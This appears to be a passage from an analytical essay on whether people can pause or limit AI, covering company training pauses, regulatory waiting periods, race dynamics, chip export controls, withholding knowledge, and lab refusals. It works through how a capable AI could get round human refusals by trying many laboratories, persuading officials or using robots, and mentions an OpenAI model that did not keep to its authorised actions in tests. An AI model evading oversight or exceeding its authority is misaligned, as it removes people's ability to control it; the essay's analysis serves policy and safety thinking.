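OpenAI also held back a finished model. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests it didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by 26 November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. The company may have fixed the fault, but customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned for a new version of Astra.

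The last pause in the table came with a second essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and behaviour, not because of an incident. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from work on its models' abilities to work on safety and security, and Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January.

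These cases show that a company can stop training its own models, and within days if it is worried enough. They are much weaker evidence about whether society could limit AI, because nobody outside the companies forced them to stop and each pause was meant to make further training safe. In November METR still judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before.

### A speed limit

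According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei now wants Congress to slow all AI developers down by making them wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its most advanced models this way, except for safety research.

This is a permission delay like Luuk's. Suppose AI gets good enough to build its successor in a month. Without a waiting period, a company could produce twelve generations a year. With a 90-day wait after each one, it could produce three, or four if building a model took no time at all. The delay limits how many generations the company can produce, but not how much better each one is.

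Under another of Amodei's proposals, according to UA.News, a regulator could ban the release of a model that tests showed to be too dangerous, which would be a real refusal. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed people. Unlike a waiting period, this would cap ability, but somebody would have to measure that ability and enforce the cap.

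The US government had shown little interest in either. The Associated Press reported on 29 September that President Donald Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. On the same day, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. ETV Bharat notes that his administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves.

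### Rivals who keep going

A company that pauses alone may fall behind. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic and OpenAI were both talking about slowing down. It also gives Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead.

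The problem can be put as a simple game. The table shows how well company A does, with higher numbers being better, and company B faces the same choice:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3 | 1 |
| A continues | 4 | 2 |

A does better by continuing, whatever B does. B reasons in the same way, so both continue and score 2, although both would score 3 if they paused together. Now suppose A values winning the race at only 2.5 because it thinks winning could end in disaster. A would pause if B paused, but would still continue if B continued. An agreement between companies with these values could hold, as long as each could check what the other was doing. Amodei's request for a law and his proposal to put independent evaluators inside AI companies address this problem.

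thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic makes the race worse. The company tries to stay among the leaders so that others will copy its safety practices, but trying to stay ahead also gives those others a reason to go faster. Luuk has a related doubt about limiting AI's intelligence directly. If one developer deliberately keeps its system weak, another can build the strong one. If progress is slow enough for people to intervene, he argues, it is also slow enough for them to restrict what AI controls, and they could keep the benefits of a capable system.

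Employees can refuse too, but others can often do the work instead. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Google let its contract lapse the next year, and other companies took over the work. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and the company continued its research.

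Governments have more power than employees because they can refuse to supply whole countries. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. If Amodei is right that the gap is six to 12 months, the restrictions have not kept Chinese companies far behind. Nobody knows how much of the gap the restrictions caused. A ban that included every major chip maker and every country would be much harder to get around, because ASML's machines take years to copy. But governments that see AI as a source of power over one another would have to agree to it.

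### Keeping knowledge back

Physicists tried the third kind of refusal in early 1939, soon after the discovery that uranium nuclei can split. Leo Szilard asked his colleagues not to publish results that might help someone build a bomb. The attempt failed because Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris would not join it and published their finding that each split releases enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible.

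The second attempt, in 1940, went better. American journals began sending papers on fission to a committee led by the physicist Gregory Breit, and authors agreed to delay publication. One withheld result came from Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University, which had found that pure graphite works well for slowing neutrons in a reactor because it absorbs few of them. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite in early 1941 and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce.

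Some historians and physicists think the secrecy mattered a great deal, because the Germans would have recognized their mistake if they had seen Fermi's figure. Others, including the historian Mark Walker, think it made little difference, because German scientists knew about the impurities and the army judged purer graphite too expensive. Germany also decided in 1942 not to attempt the enormous industrial effort that a bomb required.

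Secrecy did less to hold back ideas. While one American paper on making bomb material in a reactor remained unpublished, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reached much the same idea in Germany in July 1940. Secrecy could also reveal that a project existed. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing in Western journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

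A strong reasoner would be good at both of these things, so withholding an idea from a superintelligence may achieve little. Withholding a measurement could work better, because reasoning alone cannot always replace it. Bothe couldn't have worked out the properties of pure graphite by thinking harder about his impure sample. He would have needed a better sample or somebody else's data.

People can't take back what they have already published, but developers can leave some of it out of a model's training data. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology before training a set of small models. The models had little knowledge of the subject, and further training didn't easily add it, but they could still use the information if someone included it in a prompt. Developers would also need to limit what a model with internet access can look up.

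Luuk recommends both measures and says his simulations show that even a superintelligence takes longer when it starts with less knowledge. His main results don't show this clearly. In the digital versions without delays, the superintelligence took about 13 units of time when it started with 70% of the facts and useless hypotheses were mixed in, but 10.5 when it started with 10%. Other settings differed between those runs. He says he did find longer times in a separate comparison that held the other settings fixed, but he doesn't give the figures.

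### Helpers who don't know whom they serve

A technician at a remote laboratory may receive an order from a drug company whose scientists used AI to design the experiment, which is now ordinary practice. Checking the customer's identity would show that the company is real, but not how much of the experiment came from an AI or what the AI might do with the result. A laboratory that refused every order involving AI would turn away many legitimate customers, who could go elsewhere.

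Laboratories and suppliers are therefore more likely to refuse work because it is dangerous than because an AI requested it. This decision is easier because they can look at the order itself. An AI doing useful research would then get the help it asked for and learn from the results.

Even a nearly universal refusal may fail if the AI needs only one helper. Suppose it could approach 100 laboratories and each had a 1% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would agree is

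1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The calculation changes if laboratories report suspicious requests. Suppose each request has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of leading to a report that ends the whole attempt. If neither happens, the AI tries again. Its chance of succeeding before being reported is then 1/11, or about 9%, however many laboratories there are. The reporting duty in the November DNA policy may therefore matter more than any single supplier's refusal. The duty works only if somebody acts on the reports and the AI can't return under another name.

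### Persuading people to say yes

The 1% in this example may be too low if AI is good at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more relevant because people gave something up rather than merely saying they had changed their minds. But donating breaks no rules and carries little risk, so the study doesn't show how well AI could persuade a technician to run a forbidden experiment that could end their career.

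Luuk would require more than one person to approve helping an AI, as he recommends for other dangerous actions, so that persuading one person isn't enough. If an AI had a 20% chance of persuading any one official and needed approval from three who decided independently, its chance of persuading all three would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. An organisation can also confirm people's identities through separate channels, keep records that others inspect, and limit what each person can hand over.

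It is hard to keep the approvals independent, however. If the second and third officials usually sign whatever the first has signed, the AI's chance of getting all three signatures is closer to 20%. The AI may also have many targets. If it tried 100 organisations that each required three independent approvals, it would have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. Luuk accepts that an AI making many attempts could break weakly protected systems sooner. Divided authority is therefore more useful for protecting a few important systems, such as a national power grid, than when the AI needs only one of a thousand laboratories.

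An AI might also get help without tricking anyone, by making an honest offer of money, a cure or an advantage over a competitor. If it had a promising cancer drug and needed a laboratory to test it, many people would think, with good reason, that it was wrong to refuse. A policy of refusing all help would block that drug as well as harmful projects.

### Robots instead of helpers

If machines could do the physical work, an AI would no longer need people to agree to help. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages by which AI could transform physical production. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this system could double in size about once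 a year with current physical technology. In the last, much more speculative stage, production uses machines on the scale of molecules and could double far faster.

The first stage depends entirely on people's cooperation. The second depends on it less as the number of robots grows, but would still take years. Suppose the world had a million robots that could do most manual work. After ten doublings it would have about a billion, comparable to a large part of the human workforce. That would take ten years if each doubling took a year, or about four and a half if the first took a year and each later one took 80% as long as the one before. Somebody would also have to build the first million. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, but most are built for a few repetitive tasks.

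An AI could escape a refusal without replacing the whole human workforce, though. It might need only enough robots to run one laboratory, or to keep a few data centres and power stations working. The laboratory would be easier, because a power station needs fuel or spare parts from mines and factories that have suppliers of their own. A chip factory depends on thousands of companies. People could therefore lose the power to stop particular experiments long before they lost the power to stop chip production.

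People would probably choose to give up much of their power to limit AI by refusing to help it. Laboratories buy robots because robots work at night and make fewer mistakes, and each robot takes over a task that a person could have refused to do. The owner can still switch the robots off, but has to notice a reason to, and the technician who might have noticed one while handling every sample is no longer there.
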